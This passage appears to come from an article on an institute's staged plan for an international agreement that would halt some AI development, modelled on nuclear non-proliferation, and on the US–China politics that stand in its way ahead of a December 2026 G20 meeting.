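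The institute wants the coalition to press non-member countries to stop too, as the nuclear powers do with countries that seek the bomb. It recommends reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Sharing test methods and reporting incidents would fit in the first stage. The institute thinks its plan could work technically but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

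An objector can fairly say that this was always the difficulty. But in 2022 people usually attributed it to the Chinese government, and in November 2026 it was at least as visible in the US government. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are the main issue they have yet to settle.
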